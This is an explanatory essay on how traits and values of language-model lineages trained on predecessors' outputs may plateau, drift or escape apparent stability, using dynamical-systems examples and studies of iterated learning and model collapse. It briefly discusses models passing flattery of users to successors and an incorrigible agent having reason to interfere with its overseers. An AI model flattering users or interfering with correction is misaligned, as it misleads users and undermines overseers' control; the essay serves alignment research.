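# Metastable plateaus and transients that look like attractors in short training experiments

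## What does it mean for a line of models to have settled?

Language models learn from text, and other language models now write a growing share of that text. In the simplest closed loop, one model answers a set of prompts, a second model learns from those answers and then answers prompts itself, and a third learns from the second model's answers. This chain of models is a lineage, and each round of producing data and training on it is a generation. Models pass on style and character as well as facts. A model that flatters its users writes flattering answers, and the successor that learns from them may flatter more, less or about as much.

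*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a short algorithm. The researchers fine-tune an original model (train it a little further) on a small set of examples that show some trait, sample answers from the result, fine-tune on those answers, sample again, and so on. The loop has two possible designs, which differ in the model each generation starts from. In a restart design, every generation starts from the same original model, so only the dataset passes down. In a continual design, each generation starts from its predecessor's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

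The practical worry is about values, because developers already use models to write training data, and models may come to do much of the work of building their successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which alignment-related outcomes shift over a limited number of updates, and leaves open how goals and constraints change over longer sequences. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) offers some encouraging but thin evidence that models which repeatedly edited themselves kept the core vocabulary of their stated values. But in one run of 101 iterations by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a blind judge could not tell the edited versions from their predecessors at any of 20 sampled steps. Keeping the same words through edits with so little detectable effect does not show that values would survive larger changes.

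### The hope of a basin

The best-known case for optimism is *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A corrigible agent, in his broad sense, helps the people in charge of it find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes and stay in control. Christiano claimed that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

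Christiano argues that, in general, an agent prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences. If it holds a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion passes to its successors, or grows. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It can want this before it knows exactly what those preferences are, because even a rough idea of them includes the overseer's wish for the agent to understand them better. So errors should shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano contrasts walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes turn small missteps back towards the path.

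He called the argument "not at all formal", granted that some small changes to a mind would still make it incorrigible, and accepted that learned corrigibility can fail in the same ways as other learned behaviour. Later writers have questioned the basin image itself. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, from 2022, discusses whether values might have a basin of their own. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. On this account, they need corrigibility because an agent without it has reason to interfere.

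On that last reading, the engineers supply the correction, whereas on Christiano's own reading the agent does so by choosing what to build. Neither happens in the loop that Roe and colleagues study, where a model answers questions about work and health and a training algorithm carries out the remaining steps. If such a lineage has a basin, the basin must have another source, perhaps the original model to which a restart design keeps returning. Whether it has one is an empirical question, but experiments can help answer it only once the terms are exact.

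### States, maps and attractors

The terms come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies things that change by a rule. The *state* is what one must know about the system now to apply the rule, and the *update map* is the rule that turns one state into the next. For a savings account, the state is the balance, and the update map might be to add 2% interest each year and then withdraw 50. For a lineage of models, the state is the dataset passed from one generation to the next in a restart design, or the weights in a continual design. The update map is a whole round of sampling and training. Because sampling is random, the same state can lead to different next states.

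A *fixed point* is a state that the map leaves unchanged. The account has one at 2,500, where the interest exactly covers the withdrawal. This fixed point does not attract nearby balances. A balance of 2,490 falls a little further below 2,500 every year. After twenty years it is about 2,485, and a saver with twenty annual statements might well call it stable, but the money runs out after roughly 280 years.

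An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which the system returns from all nearby starting points and where it then stays. Room temperature is an attractor for a cup of coffee, hot or iced. An attractor's *restoring force* is the tendency of the map to reverse a displacement from it, and its *basin* is all the starting points that lead to it. A *transient* is temporary behaviour during the approach to an attractor, such as the coffee's changing temperature as it cools. The *relaxation time* is how long a displacement takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. A cup that starts 50 degrees above room temperature and is 18 degrees above it half an hour later has a relaxation time of about half an hour.

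A *plateau*, by contrast, depends on the instrument as well as the system. It is a stretch of time over which a measured quantity changes by less than the observer can detect, whatever the cause. The hour hand of a clock is on a plateau for anyone who watches it for ten seconds. Measurements of models are coarse too. Roe and colleagues count a trait as amplified only if its score, on a scale of 1 to 100, is at least 15 points above its starting level in some generation from the fourth on. They chose this margin because the scores are noisy. A trait that gained half a point per generation for twenty generations would rise only 10 points, so it would not count.

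### Three loops, one flat line

Suppose a judge rates some trait of a model at 60 out of 100, and the score x changes from one generation to the next by the simplest possible rule,

x(t+1) = x* + a · (x(t) − x*),

where x* is the fixed point of the loop and a is the fraction of a displacement that survives one generation. For a between 0 and 1 the relaxation time is −1/ln a generations. Three settings of these numbers give a line that looks flat.

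In a *restoring* loop, x* is 60 and a is 0.5. Any disturbance halves each generation, and the relaxation time is about a generation and a half. In an *inert* loop, a is 1. The score stays where it is, and if something moved it, it would not return. In a *slowly departing* loop, x* is 40 and a is 0.99. The score is falling toward 40, with a relaxation time of about 100 generations.

| Loop | Undisturbed, generation 20 | Undisturbed, generation 300 | Pushed to 50 at the start, generation 20 |
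|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Inert | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Slowly departing | 56.4 | 41.0 | 48.2 |

If the judge's ratings vary by five points, the undisturbed runs can't be told apart at generation 20. A push makes it possible to identify the restoring loop within about four generations, but it does little to separate the inert loop from the slowly departing one (50 versus 48.2).

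The slowly departing loop does have an attractor, and its basin includes the starting point, but the lineage has not reached it yet. Someone can therefore be right that a training loop has an attractor and wrong about where it is. The inert loop would also move more in practice than it does on paper. With a random step of half a point per generation, the score typically drifts about two points in 20 generations and nearly nine in 300, because nothing pulls it back. Real lineages can also hold still for more complicated reasons. For example, a lineage may stay in a local basin until chance eventually carries it out.

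### A sentence that never quite settles

A loop that takes much less compute than training shows several of these behaviours. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave a model one sentence, asked it to rephrase the sentence without changing the meaning, and repeatedly fed each answer back in with the same instruction and no memory of earlier rounds. The state is the current sentence, and the update map is the combination of the model, the instruction and the method of picking words. "Markovian" means that the next state depends only on the current one.

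The first experiment used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one). Given "We begin with a prologue", the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote "We start with a prologue". Given that, it wrote "We begin with a prologue" again. Greedy decoding leaves almost nothing to chance, so when a sentence comes up again, the same sentences follow it as before, and the model keeps alternating between these two. The two sentences form a *recurrent set*, one that the chain never leaves once it enters. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same opening, moved at once to a different pair, "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", and never returned to the opening, which was therefore transient for that model.

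Geng and colleagues call such cycles attractors. Under the stricter definition, repetition isn't enough evidence, because it shows only that the chain stays in the cycle, and an attractor must also draw in nearby sentences. Llama's chain did enter its pair from outside, but Qwen's started inside its cycle, so it doesn't show what would happen to a slightly different sentence.

Then they switched to sampling, where the model draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. Qwen produced only its two sentences in every round the paper prints, up to round 50. Because this method discards the least likely tokens, other sentences may be impossible or only rare, and fifty rounds are not enough to tell which.

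Llama's sentence grew from 22 words at round 5 to 36 at round 50, but its length first plateaued for about fifteen rounds. It had 24 words at round 10 and 22 at round 20, so anyone who stopped measuring then would have reported that it levels off at a little over twenty. It then reached 27 words at round 30 and 35 at round 40, and by round 50 the prologue is "laying a solid foundation" for what follows. This is a single chain, and length is a crude measure of a sentence.

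In a longer run, Geng and colleagues took 450 sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news reports and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each one 500 times in succession, again with sampling. Most chains kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. Yet between steps 451 and 500, 66% to 76% of the chains, depending on the collection, still produced at least one sentence that had never occurred before. The researchers also estimated transition probabilities from the first half of each chain and calculated the long-run frequencies they imply. These predicted the second half slightly less well than the frequencies observed in the first half did. The researchers concluded that the chains had not reached a steady regime in 500 steps. In theory, a chain with finitely many possible sentences must eventually enter a recurrent set, but that set may be enormous, and the theorem gives no useful limit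 on how long this takes.

Only the text changes from round to round while the model's weights stay fixed, and Geng and colleagues distinguish this loop from training on model output. The chains therefore illustrate the definitions but are not evidence about lines of models.

### A fourth clock

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a single-author preprint, is useful for relating a loop through text to a loop through weights. It describes a language model as three iterated processes, or clocks. The first counts layers. To predict a token, the model passes its internal representation of the text through between 6 and about 100 layers, each of which adds an update. The second counts tokens. After picking a token, the model appends it to the text and runs through all the layers again. The third counts training steps, each of which shifts the weights by an amount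 proportional to a small learning rate.

Layer computation, token generation and training happen on nested timescales. The model runs through all its layers for each token, and its weights don't change while it writes. Researchers can therefore treat the weights as constants when they study a rephrasing chain.

Self-training breaks the separation because the text that a model produces becomes training data. Events on the token clock now alter the weights, and the altered weights produce the next batch of text. Farid calls the resulting succession of model versions "a fourth and much slower clock". One tick is one generation of a lineage, including all its sampled answers and training steps. Settling on a faster clock does not show that the lineage has settled. Each round of training can converge, with its error curve flat by the end, while the models from successive rounds drift steadily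 apart.

Farid adds a caution about layers that applies at least as well to generations of models. An attractor describes long-run behavior, and a process that stops after a few dozen steps has no long run, so he holds that one must replace such notions with finite-time versions. A lineage of twenty generations has fewer steps than many models have layers. If a trait's score stays level for N generations, what can an experimenter conclude about generation N + 1, or about generation 10N?

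## How can a lineage stay nearly constant for many generations and then leave?

How well N generations of level scores predict the next one depends on why the scores are level. Ecologists have the same problem with animal and plant populations, and Alan Hastings and colleagues drew attention to it in "Transient phenomena in ecology" (*Science*, 2018). According to the summary of that line of work in *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (Pasion and Magpantay, 2026), a population can stay far from its long-run behaviour for many generations, and the environment need not change just before the population shifts. Similarly, if a model lineage changes character at generation 60, the cause may not be anything that went wrong at generation 59.

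Four causes of such delays carry over most naturally to lineages: a weak pull on faithful copies, chance escape over a barrier, slow passage near a saddle, and slow passage through the remnant of a vanished fixed point. The worked numbers for each are illustrative, not taken from any real model.

### Faithful copying with a weak pull

Researchers on language evolution study *iterated learning*, in which each person in a chain learns a language from examples the previous person produced. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible language a probability before any examples arrive, and combines it with the examples to get a posterior. The prior represents whatever makes one language easier to learn than another,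 whether or not that is innate.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner samples a language from its posterior, the probability of finding a given language far down the chain approaches that language's prior probability. The starting language stops mattering because it was only one piece of evidence, while the prior acts again in every generation. The number of examples each learner sees affects only how fast this happens, provided that there is no language the chain can enter but never leave.

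To see how much it affects the speed, suppose that a fraction θ of a model's answers flatter the user. The successor sees n answers, of which x flatter, and its prior over θ is a Beta(a, b) distribution. Beta distributions are a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with mean m = a/(a + b). The two parameters act like a flattering answers and b plain ones that the learner has already seen, so the posterior mean is (x + a)/(n + a + b). Since x is nθ on average, the expected gap to the prior mean shrinks by a fixed factor:

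E[θ(t+1)] − m = n/(n + a + b) · (θ(t) − m).

With a = b = 1, the prior is flat with a mean of 0.5, and a lineage that starts at 0.9 is 0.4 above it. With 10 examples per generation, this expected gap is multiplied by 10/12 each generation, and after ten generations the expected fraction is 0.565. With 1,000 examples, the multiplier is 1000/1002, and after ten generations the expected fraction is still 0.892. The relaxation times are about 5.5 and 500 generations, so only the second lineage looks stable over ten generations, although the expected fraction approaches 0.5 in both.

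Griffiths and Kalish state the general rule that the closer the second eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix is to 1, the longer the starting state influences the chain. This eigenvalue measures how much of the most persistent displacement remains after one step. In the flattery example, it is exactly n/(n + a + b).

These figures are averages over many lineages, and individual lineages vary much more. With 1,000 examples, the average moves by only 0.008 in ten generations, while sampling noise spreads individual lineages around it with a standard deviation of about 0.04. One lineage at 0.94 and another at 0.85 would be unremarkable. An experimenter would have to average over more than a hundred lineages to distinguish the drift from the noise. When lineages converge to a flat prior, each one keeps wandering over the whole range, and only the average over lineages settles at 0.5.

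Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, used a symmetric version of this model to study how people learn which of two words goes with an object. They point out that when n is fairly large, the posterior mean is close to the observed fraction x/n whatever the prior, so learners with quite different biases give nearly the same answers. In their experiments, a bias towards using one word consistently was not apparent in the responses of one generation of participants, but it became very clear after a few generations. Similarly, an error of a fifth of a percentage point per generation is hard to detect by testing how faithfully one model copies its predecessor, but it determines where the lineage goes.

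The learner in this model draws its value of θ at random from the posterior. If it adopted the posterior mean instead, the average gap would shrink by the same factor, with less noise. *Words as alleles* shows that passing on frequencies through Bayesian learners is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, the standard account of how gene variants spread or vanish by chance. The examples correspond to the population, so a trait drifts slowly through a large dataset for the same reason that a variant drifts slowly in a large population. If the lineages of Roe and colleagues hold a trait better when each generation trains on more examples, this model predicts that result even with no basin around the trait.

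Where a lineage ends up depends on how its learners choose among hypotheses. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models and assumes that each generation adopts the most probable hypothesis. On its analysis, the chain concentrates on one peak of the prior instead of reproducing the whole prior, so a hypothesis that is only slightly less favoured at the start disappears. For a prior that gives one habit 60% and another 40%, this result would leave no lineages with the second habit in the long run, compared with about 40% if learners sampled habits in proportion to their probability.

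Both results assume that every learner starts with the same prior. A restart design fits this assumption well. In a continual design, the weights carry over between generations, so the prior changes and the formula no longer predicts where the lineage will go.

As with the slowly departing loop, nothing pulls a lineage of this kind back to its plateau. The average over lineages moves fastest at the start and slows as it nears its destination. With ten times as many examples, it moves about ten times more slowly.

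### Escape over a barrier

More data can lengthen a language's stay by far more than that when learners pick the most probable hypothesis. In an example similar to Griffiths and Kalish's two-language case, the prior favours language A over language B by 60 to 40, and one example in ten fits the other language instead of the one being spoken. If each learner sees an odd number of examples, the prior is too weak to outweigh the majority, so the learner adopts whichever language most of the examples fit. With five examples, the majority fits the wrong language with probability 0.0086, and a language lasts about 117 generations on average. With fifteen examples, the probability falls to 0.000034, and a language lasts about 30,000 generations, roughly 250 times as long.

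The example also qualifies Ren and colleagues' result. When the data are noisy, the chain keeps switching between peaks of the prior at long intervals instead of settling on one. In this example it spends half its time in each language, even though A has the higher prior probability.

Either language is a *metastable* state. It has a restoring force, because one or two misleading examples in a generation make no difference, but chance eventually produces enough of them at once. Physicists describe such escapes with a landscape of valleys. A particle at position x slides downhill on a curve of height V(x), while random kicks of strength D push it about:

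dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2D) dW,

where dW stands for the random kicks. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers found how long the particle takes on average to cross from one valley into the next:

τ ≈ 2π / √(V″(floor) · |V″(top)|) · exp(ΔV/D).

The V″ terms are the curvatures at the valley floor and at the top of the barrier, and ΔV is the height of the barrier above the floor. The formula is accurate when ΔV is several times larger than D.

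The landscape V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 has valley floors at −1 and 1, where the curvature is 2, and a top at 0, where the curvature is −1. The barrier is 0.25 high. With D = 0.05, the mean crossing time is 4.44 × e⁵, or about 660 time units. With D = 0.025, it is 4.44 × e¹⁰, or about 98,000 units. In both cases, a small displacement inside the valley relaxes in half a unit.

The two particles look much alike while they remain in their valleys. Each jitters around its valley floor, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 for the noisier one and 0.11 for the quieter one, but the quieter one stays about 150 times longer. In a lineage, much of the noise comes from drawing a finite dataset, and doubling the dataset roughly halves the variance of that noise. If the barrier stayed the same, doubling the dataset could make a lineage that behaves like the noisier particle behave like the quieter one.

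The speed of recovery is an equally poor guide to when a lineage will leave. A lineage that returns from every small push within a generation or two may have an exit time of hundreds of generations or of millions, because recovery depends on the curvature of the valley floor, while escape depends mostly on the height of the barrier. Small pushes never bring the lineage near the top of the barrier, so they don't measure its height.

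Escape is also approximately memoryless. The probability that the particle is still in its valley after a time t is close to exp(−t/τ). With τ = 660, a particle that has already stayed for 660 units should stay another 660 on average, the same as at the start. One particle in ten leaves within the first 70 units, and one in ten is still there after 1,500. Lineages with the same recipe and starting point would thus leave at very different times, and only 3% would leave within 20 units.

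The lineages that remain look as if they had reached equilibrium. Mathematicians call the pattern of their states a *quasi-stationary distribution*, one that keeps its shape as long as one counts only the lineages that have not yet left. Formally, if the state X starts with such a distribution ν and T is the time of exit, then

P(X(t) in A, given T > t) = ν(A)

for every set of states A and every time t. The textbook example is an animal population that keeps about the same size for a long time although its only true equilibrium is extinction. Nothing in the distribution changes as the exit approaches, because the exit isn't approaching. It is equally likely in every generation.

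Averaging over lineages can hide these plateaus and sudden drops. If fifty lineages sit at 60 points and each drops suddenly to 40 at a different time, their mean slides gradually from 60 to 40, much as it would if every lineage were drifting under a weak pull. The individual curves show the difference, because a lineage under a weak pull wanders through the values in between, while one held back by a barrier spends almost no time there.

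### Passage near a saddle

A lineage can also stall with no valley around it. The savings account at 2,490 stalled because it was near a fixed point that repels. In a system with more than one dimension, such a point can be a *saddle*, which attracts along some directions and repels along at least one. Someone coming down a ridge towards a mountain pass, for example, lingers where the ground is almost level, then descends on one side or the other. Ecologists call this slow passage near a saddle a crawl-by. A language model has very many dimensions, so a lineage could converge in most respects, such as format and vocabulary, while one small deviation grows.

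Near the saddle the deviation grows by a constant factor. If it starts at δ₀ and grows by a fraction r in each generation, it reaches size δ after

t = ln(δ/δ₀) / ln(1 + r)

generations. A deviation of 0.001 that grows by 5% a generation takes about 80 generations to reach 0.05. If 0.05 is the smallest change that the test can detect, the lineage is on a plateau all that time. It then needs only about 47 more generations to reach 0.5. The rule hasn't changed in between. Growth by 5% of almost nothing simply looks like no growth.

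Because of the logarithm, approaching the saddle more closely adds little time. A starting deviation ten times smaller adds 47 generations, and one a hundred times smaller adds 94. Pasion and Magpantay prove a similar bound that does not require a fixed point. If the speed at which a measured quantity changes grows at a rate of at least m, that speed must pass a threshold S within a time of (1/m) · ln(S/S₀), where S₀ is the initial speed.

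Noise limits how long a lineage can stay near the saddle, because it keeps pushing the lineage away. Suppose a lineage starts exactly on the saddle and takes a random step of about 0.001 in each generation. It then reaches a deviation of 0.05 after about 70 generations on average, with a standard deviation of about 23. If the noise is ten times weaker, the average rises by 47 generations and the standard deviation stays the same. The direction is also random, so half of these lineages would leave upwards and half downwards. Copies of one model could therefore end up with opposite traits while their average stayed flat throughout.

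In the epidemic model that Pasion and Magpantay study, the host population changes slowly until the disease-free state turns from stable to unstable, with no visible sign. Almost no one is infected at that point, so the outbreak is delayed while the few remaining cases multiply. In the related "honeymoon period" of an infectious disease, cases stay close to zero while the number of people who could catch it keeps rising, and case counts alone don't reveal the rise.

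A lineage can stay near a state long after that state becomes unstable. Suppose a deviation of 0.001 initially has a growth rate of −5% per generation, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each generation. The state becomes unstable at generation 50, when the deviation has shrunk to about 0.0003. The deviation returns to 0.001 around generation 100 and reaches 0.05 around generation 152. An experiment during the first 50 generations would correctly find that the lineage reverses a small push, but that finding would no longer hold at generation 150.

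### The ghost of a vanished fixed point

Slow motion can even outlast the fixed point that caused it. The simplest case is a quantity that follows

dx/dt = μ + x².

When μ is negative, there are two fixed points, a stable one at −√(−μ) and an unstable one at +√(−μ). As μ rises, the two approach each other. They merge at μ = 0 and vanish, in what mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation. When μ is slightly above zero, the quantity always increases and there is nowhere for it to rest, but near x = 0 it increases very slowly. Mathematicians call this slow stretch a *ghost* or a bottleneck. The time to pass through all of it is

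T = π/√μ.

The passage takes about 31 units of time at a distance of μ = 0.01 past the bifurcation, and about 314 at μ = 0.0001. Making μ four times smaller doubles the passage time.

To apply this to a trait, let one unit of time be a generation, let x = 0 be a score of 50 and let one unit of x be 100 points. With μ = 0.001, the full passage takes about 99 generations, and the score spends about 64 of them between 45 and 55. In the middle 20 generations it moves by about two points, well within a noisy judge's margin of error, and it later accelerates and leaves the plateau. Argasinski, Bedi and Broom (2026) describe the same pattern in their study of competing animal strategies, *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, where trajectories seem to be in a stable state for some time and then switch rapidly to the real resting point.

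In the first half of the bottleneck, lineages that start at different points move closer together, as they would near a real attractor, and a lineage pushed backwards recovers most of the lost distance. The gaps between lineages widen in the second half. All of them leave in the same direction, and if they started together and there is little noise, they leave at nearly the same time.

For a chain of models, μ would be some feature of the training recipe, such as the share of human-written text in each generation's data. A lineage might have a true attractor when that share is 10% and none when it is 9%. At 9%, the trait would stay nearly constant for a long time before changing. An engineer who tested the recipe at 10% and then cut the share slightly could see the same flat line over 20 generations.

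Ghosts are hard to identify. In *Generalized Saddle-Node Ghosts and Their Composite Structures in Dynamical Systems*, Koch and Nandan (2026) note that there is no single accepted definition and give their own, which has three conditions: the motion is slowest at some point without stopping there, every trajectory eventually leaves the neighbourhood, and a saddle-node exists nearby for slightly different parameters. They say most long transients probably meet the first two, so one slow stretch in one lineage cannot establish a ghost. Establishing one would require varying the recipe and finding the setting at which the fixed point comes back.

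### Saddles or ghosts in a noisy world

Specialists disagree about whether saddles or ghosts better explain the long transients of real systems, all of which are noisy. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, argue against saddles. They simulated a saddle and a ghost under increasing noise, with 30 runs at each level. The time spent near the saddle fell steadily as the noise increased, while the time spent at the ghost stayed constant over a hundredfold range of noise and halved only when the noise reached about 0.1.

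Koch and colleagues then linked several saddles into one route and several ghosts into another. With noise, trajectories left the route of saddles at unpredictable places but stayed together along the route of ghosts. They conclude that ghosts describe cells and nerve circuits better than saddles do, because these systems switch between long-lasting states in a reliable order despite their noise.

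Other work suggests that ghosts are less robust to noise. Pasion and Magpantay cite ecological studies in which randomness shortens the transients that ghosts produce, and others in which it creates apparent long transients by moving a system between alternative states. These apparent transients would be escapes over a barrier. Noise may also lengthen transients. Koch and colleagues support the robustness of ghosts by citing a 2020 paper by Sardanyés, Raich and Alarcón titled "Noise-induced stabilization of saddle-node ghosts".

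The equation for the ghost partly reconciles these findings. If one adds random kicks of strength σ to it, their effect depends on the size of σ relative to μ^(3/4), so ghosts nearer to the bifurcation, which last longer without noise, are also more sensitive to it. With σ = 0.01, a ghost at μ = 0.01 still takes about 31 units to pass, but at μ = 0.0001 the same noise cuts the passage from 314 units to about 130. Koch and colleagues report the same robustness to noise for other values of μ, but it cannot extend to ghosts arbitrarily close to the bifurcation.

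Even so, very long plateaus are easier to get from a ghost than from a saddle. To make the 80-generation wait at the saddle ten times longer at the same growth rate, the starting deviation would have to be smaller than one part in 10¹⁷, and any sampling noise would destroy that precision. A ghost lasts ten times longer if μ is a hundred times smaller, which is an unlikely coincidence but a conceivable one. A saddle can still produce a plateau that long if the deviation grows more slowly. At 0.5% a generation instead of 5%, the same deviation of 0.001 takes nearly 800 generations to reach 0.05.

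### What trained models have shown so far

The pull towards a learner's own bias has the best support. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which small neural networks learned the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most", over 300 generations of ten networks each. The chains began with random meanings and moved towards monotone ones, such as "at least three", which stays true when more things are added to a group. Earlier tests had shown that single networks learn monotone meanings more easily, and the chain magnified this bias.

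Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in large language models, mostly without any training. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral had to infer which objects switch on a light, and each round used examples that the previous round had written. They named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant remark about turning off the screen to the instructions. When the evidence was weak, five of six versions of this hint led the chain to near certainty that the screen leaves the light off. The hint had less effect when the evidence was strong. This result supports the theory of the pull, but it is not direct evidence about lineages because the models' weights never changed in this test.

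Another test did include training. In each cycle, Llama-2-7B generated several answers to each prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and Llama-2-7B was then trained on the best and worst. The answers kept getting longer from cycle to cycle. Asking the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth, and the answers stayed about as helpful unless the request was too strict. Because the ranking model affects every cycle, the length toward which the lineage tends is not determined only by Llama-2-7B's prior.

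*Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) reports that a right-leaning political bias grew progressively in GPT-2, even with countermeasures against model collapse, the loss of variety that sets in when models train on their own output. Steady growth fits either a pull towards a distant, more biased state or a small initial lean that multiplies, as it does near a saddle. The shape of the curve could distinguish the two, since the change per generation shrinks as a lineage nears a destination and grows as it moves away from a saddle.

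Plateaus that end after a few generations do appear in trained language models. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on model output for ten generations in a restart design, with 50,000 passages per dataset and five independent runs per condition. They used a correlation to measure how systematically sentences with similar meanings have similar grammatical forms. When the starting text was artificial and very regular, the correlation began at 0.52, held level briefly, rose to 0.54 at generation 3, and fell to 0.33 by generation 10. With natural text, it rose to 0.47 at generation 3 and then fell to 0.31. An experiment that ended at generation 3 would have shown a stable or rising correlation.

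None of the formulas for a single quantity can produce that curve. Apart from noise, a number that follows a fixed, order-preserving rule can only keep rising or stay level after its first increase. Something else in the lineage must therefore have been changing while the correlation held steady, as the number of susceptible people does before an outbreak. Guo and colleagues explain the curve with two pressures. Learning from limited data favours regular, compressible language, which at first makes form and meaning match better. Without a reward for being understood, the same pressure then removes the distinctions that carry meaning.

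Their results with filtering support this account. The correlation was sustained when each round kept the 70% of passages that scored best on question answering, consistency and summarisation, but not when it kept a random 70%. Selecting by score gave the lineage a source of correction outside its own copying. Guo and colleagues also note that their 50,000 passages per generation pass on far more information than experiments on people usually do, which slows the amplification of bias without removing it. In an earlier experiment they cite, human participants converged on the same simple relationship within one to four generations, wherever the chain had started.

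Barrier escape, saddle passage and ghosts are still unconfirmed explanations for how these lineages behave. Showing escape over a barrier would require many lineages that leave at scattered times, and the experiments above are too short or have too few lineages for that. Showing a saddle would require tracking a deviation as it grows multiplicatively, and showing a ghost would require adjusting the recipe until a real fixed point reappears.

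The table shows how the four causes would differ in such data. "Warning" means a change in the trait's score before the exit, and "noise" means the random part of each generation's step.

| Cause of the plateau | Restoring force | Spread of exit times | Warning before exit | Effect of more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying, weak pull | None towards the plateau; a weak one towards the learner's bias | Wide for single lineages; the average is predictable | Slow drift from the first generation, often too small to detect | Smaller samples add noise and strengthen the pull, so departure comes sooner, roughly in proportion |
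| Barrier | Yes, against small displacements | As large as the mean exit time | None | Exit comes exponentially sooner |
| Saddle | In some directions only | Moderate; about 23 generations at 5% growth | A deviation that grows by a constant factor | Exit comes sooner, but only logarithmically |
| Ghost | Only on the way in | Narrow while noise is weak | Slow movement in one direction that later speeds up | Little at first; a shorter stay once noise is large relative to μ^(3/4) |

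## Why does quick recovery on a test not show that the disposition is stable?

Since a flat line fits several causes, an experimenter may disturb a lineage on purpose and watch whether it comes back. Suppose one generation learns from a bad batch of data, its honesty score drops from 0.80 to 0.50, and three generations later the score is 0.78 again. It is tempting to conclude that the loop restores honesty. Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

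1. Something disturbed the lineage, and its score fell.
2. Within a few generations the score came back.
3. The score tracks the model's disposition, so the disposition fell and came back too.
4. The loop therefore reverses displacements of the disposition, and the trait is stable.

A *disposition* is a model's underlying tendency to behave in a certain way across contexts. A *surface metric*, such as this honesty score, comes from the model's outputs on a fixed test and covers only part of that tendency. The experimenter saw the score fall and recover, but did not measure whether the disposition did the same. Perhaps the bad batch taught the model a clipped style that the judge marks down and hardly changed its honesty, in which case the experiment measured how fast the style recovers.

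### A fast score on a slow disposition

Two coupled variables are enough to make the inference fail. Let d be the disposition and s the score, both between 0 and 1, and let them change by the rules

d(t+1) = d* + 0.99 · (d(t) − d*)

s(t+1) − d(t+1) = 0.3 · (s(t) − d(t)).

Under the first rule, the disposition moves toward the fixed point d* with a relaxation time of about 100 generations, as in the slowly departing loop. Under the second, each generation removes 70% of any gap between the score and the disposition, so the relaxation time is less than one generation. If d* is 0.40, both variables start at 0.80, and a perturbation lowers only the score by 0.30, the gap shrinks to 0.09, then 0.027, then 0.008 over the next three generations.

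| Generation | Disposition | Score, undisturbed | Score, pushed down by 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.706 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.780 |
| 20 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 100 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| 300 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

After three generations the score has regained 93% of what it lost. The disposition, which the push did not affect, has meanwhile moved by about 0.01 on its way to half its starting value. The recovery reflects the factor 0.3 in the second rule, so it gives no information about the factor 0.99 in the first.

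An undisturbed control lineage makes this error easier to make, although using one is normally good practice. The control also drifts, so subtracting one lineage from the other removes the drift from the result. By generation 3 the two lineages differ by 0.008, and a careful experimenter would report an almost complete recovery.

Real disturbances will almost always affect the disposition at least a little. If 0.03 of the 0.30 push reaches it, the lineage is 0.036 below the control three generations later, a gap too small for a judge whose ratings vary by 0.05 to detect. Ten such pushes in the same direction, five generations apart, would leave the disposition about 0.24 below the control's, even though the lineage seemed to recover after each one.

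The recovery does rule out an inert score, which would have stayed at 0.50. So the loop has a restoring force on the score, but it is unclear how much else that force acts on.

### Back to the curve, then along it

On a plot of score against disposition, the states in which the two agree form a line. A lineage that starts away from the line moves almost straight to it within a few generations, then moves slowly along it towards the point where both are 0.40. Mathematicians call such a line a *slow manifold*. With more variables it may be a curve or a surface, but the motion has the same two stages. The floor of Christiano's ravine can also slope, and a walker can't tell which way it runs from the steepness of the sides.

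The general form of a fast–slow system is

ε · dx/dτ = f(x, y), dy/dτ = g(x, y),

where x stands for the fast variables, y for the slow ones, and ε is a small number that sets the ratio of their timescales. In the example it is about 0.008. The states at which the fast variables have nothing left to do satisfy f = 0. A theorem by Neil Fenichel, which *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* (2026) restates, guarantees that under certain conditions the full system has a slow manifold within a distance of order ε from those states. The main condition is that the pull towards them does not fade anywhere on the stretch in question.

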